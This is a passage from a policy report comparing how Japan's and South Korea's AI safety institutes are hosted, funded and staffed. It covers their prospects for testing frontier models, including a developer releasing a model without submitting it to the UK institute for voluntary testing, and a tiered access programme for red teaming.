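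But the two institutes also had different instructions from the start. South Korea planned an evaluation division, while Japan asked J-AISI to study standards and methods. J-AISI could have borrowed model testers from its research partners if its ministries had made testing an early priority. A research laboratory would probably have set up testing faster, though perhaps only if the government had also asked for tests.

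IPA's purchasing rules could delay the computers that J-AISI's new money is meant to buy, and its pay scale makes testers harder to hire. Ministries and the cabinet, rather than IPA, decided when to fund a test facility, and the money arrived almost two years after J-AISI opened. They also decide on the loans of officials that J-AISI was still waiting for in April 2026. Moving J-AISI to another public agency would change some of the rules but would not give it a regular budget or the missing staff.

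In South Korea, ETRI might be able to share more computers or use its royalties to pay testers. The larger investments depend on the government, which has to decide whether to build the shielded site and how many GPUs to give testers instead of developers. Legal independence would help the institute argue for these things but would not guarantee them.

Access to foreign models depends least on an institute's host, as Britain's experience shows. Britain's large institute, inside a ministry, had tested earlier versions of Mythos. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The arrangement was voluntary, and the institute's money and direct line to a minister could not make it binding.

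An institute's host agency could still matter for access to models that find security weaknesses. KISA, which was about to get Mythos 5 before the American ban, is a cybersecurity agency with an obvious use for such a model. IPA does similar work in Japan, so it might have a better claim to one than a general research laboratory would. But an agency that gets a model to protect computer networks is not necessarily allowed to test the model's own dangers or publish the results.

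Until October 2026 only some vetted American organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. On 6 October Anthropic opened another possible route for the institutes when it began accepting applications to a programme with three levels of access, one of them for red teaming by organisations. If either institute qualified, it could test the model with fewer safeguards, but only after release. It would also have to accept data retention, which could let Anthropic see the institute's testing methods.
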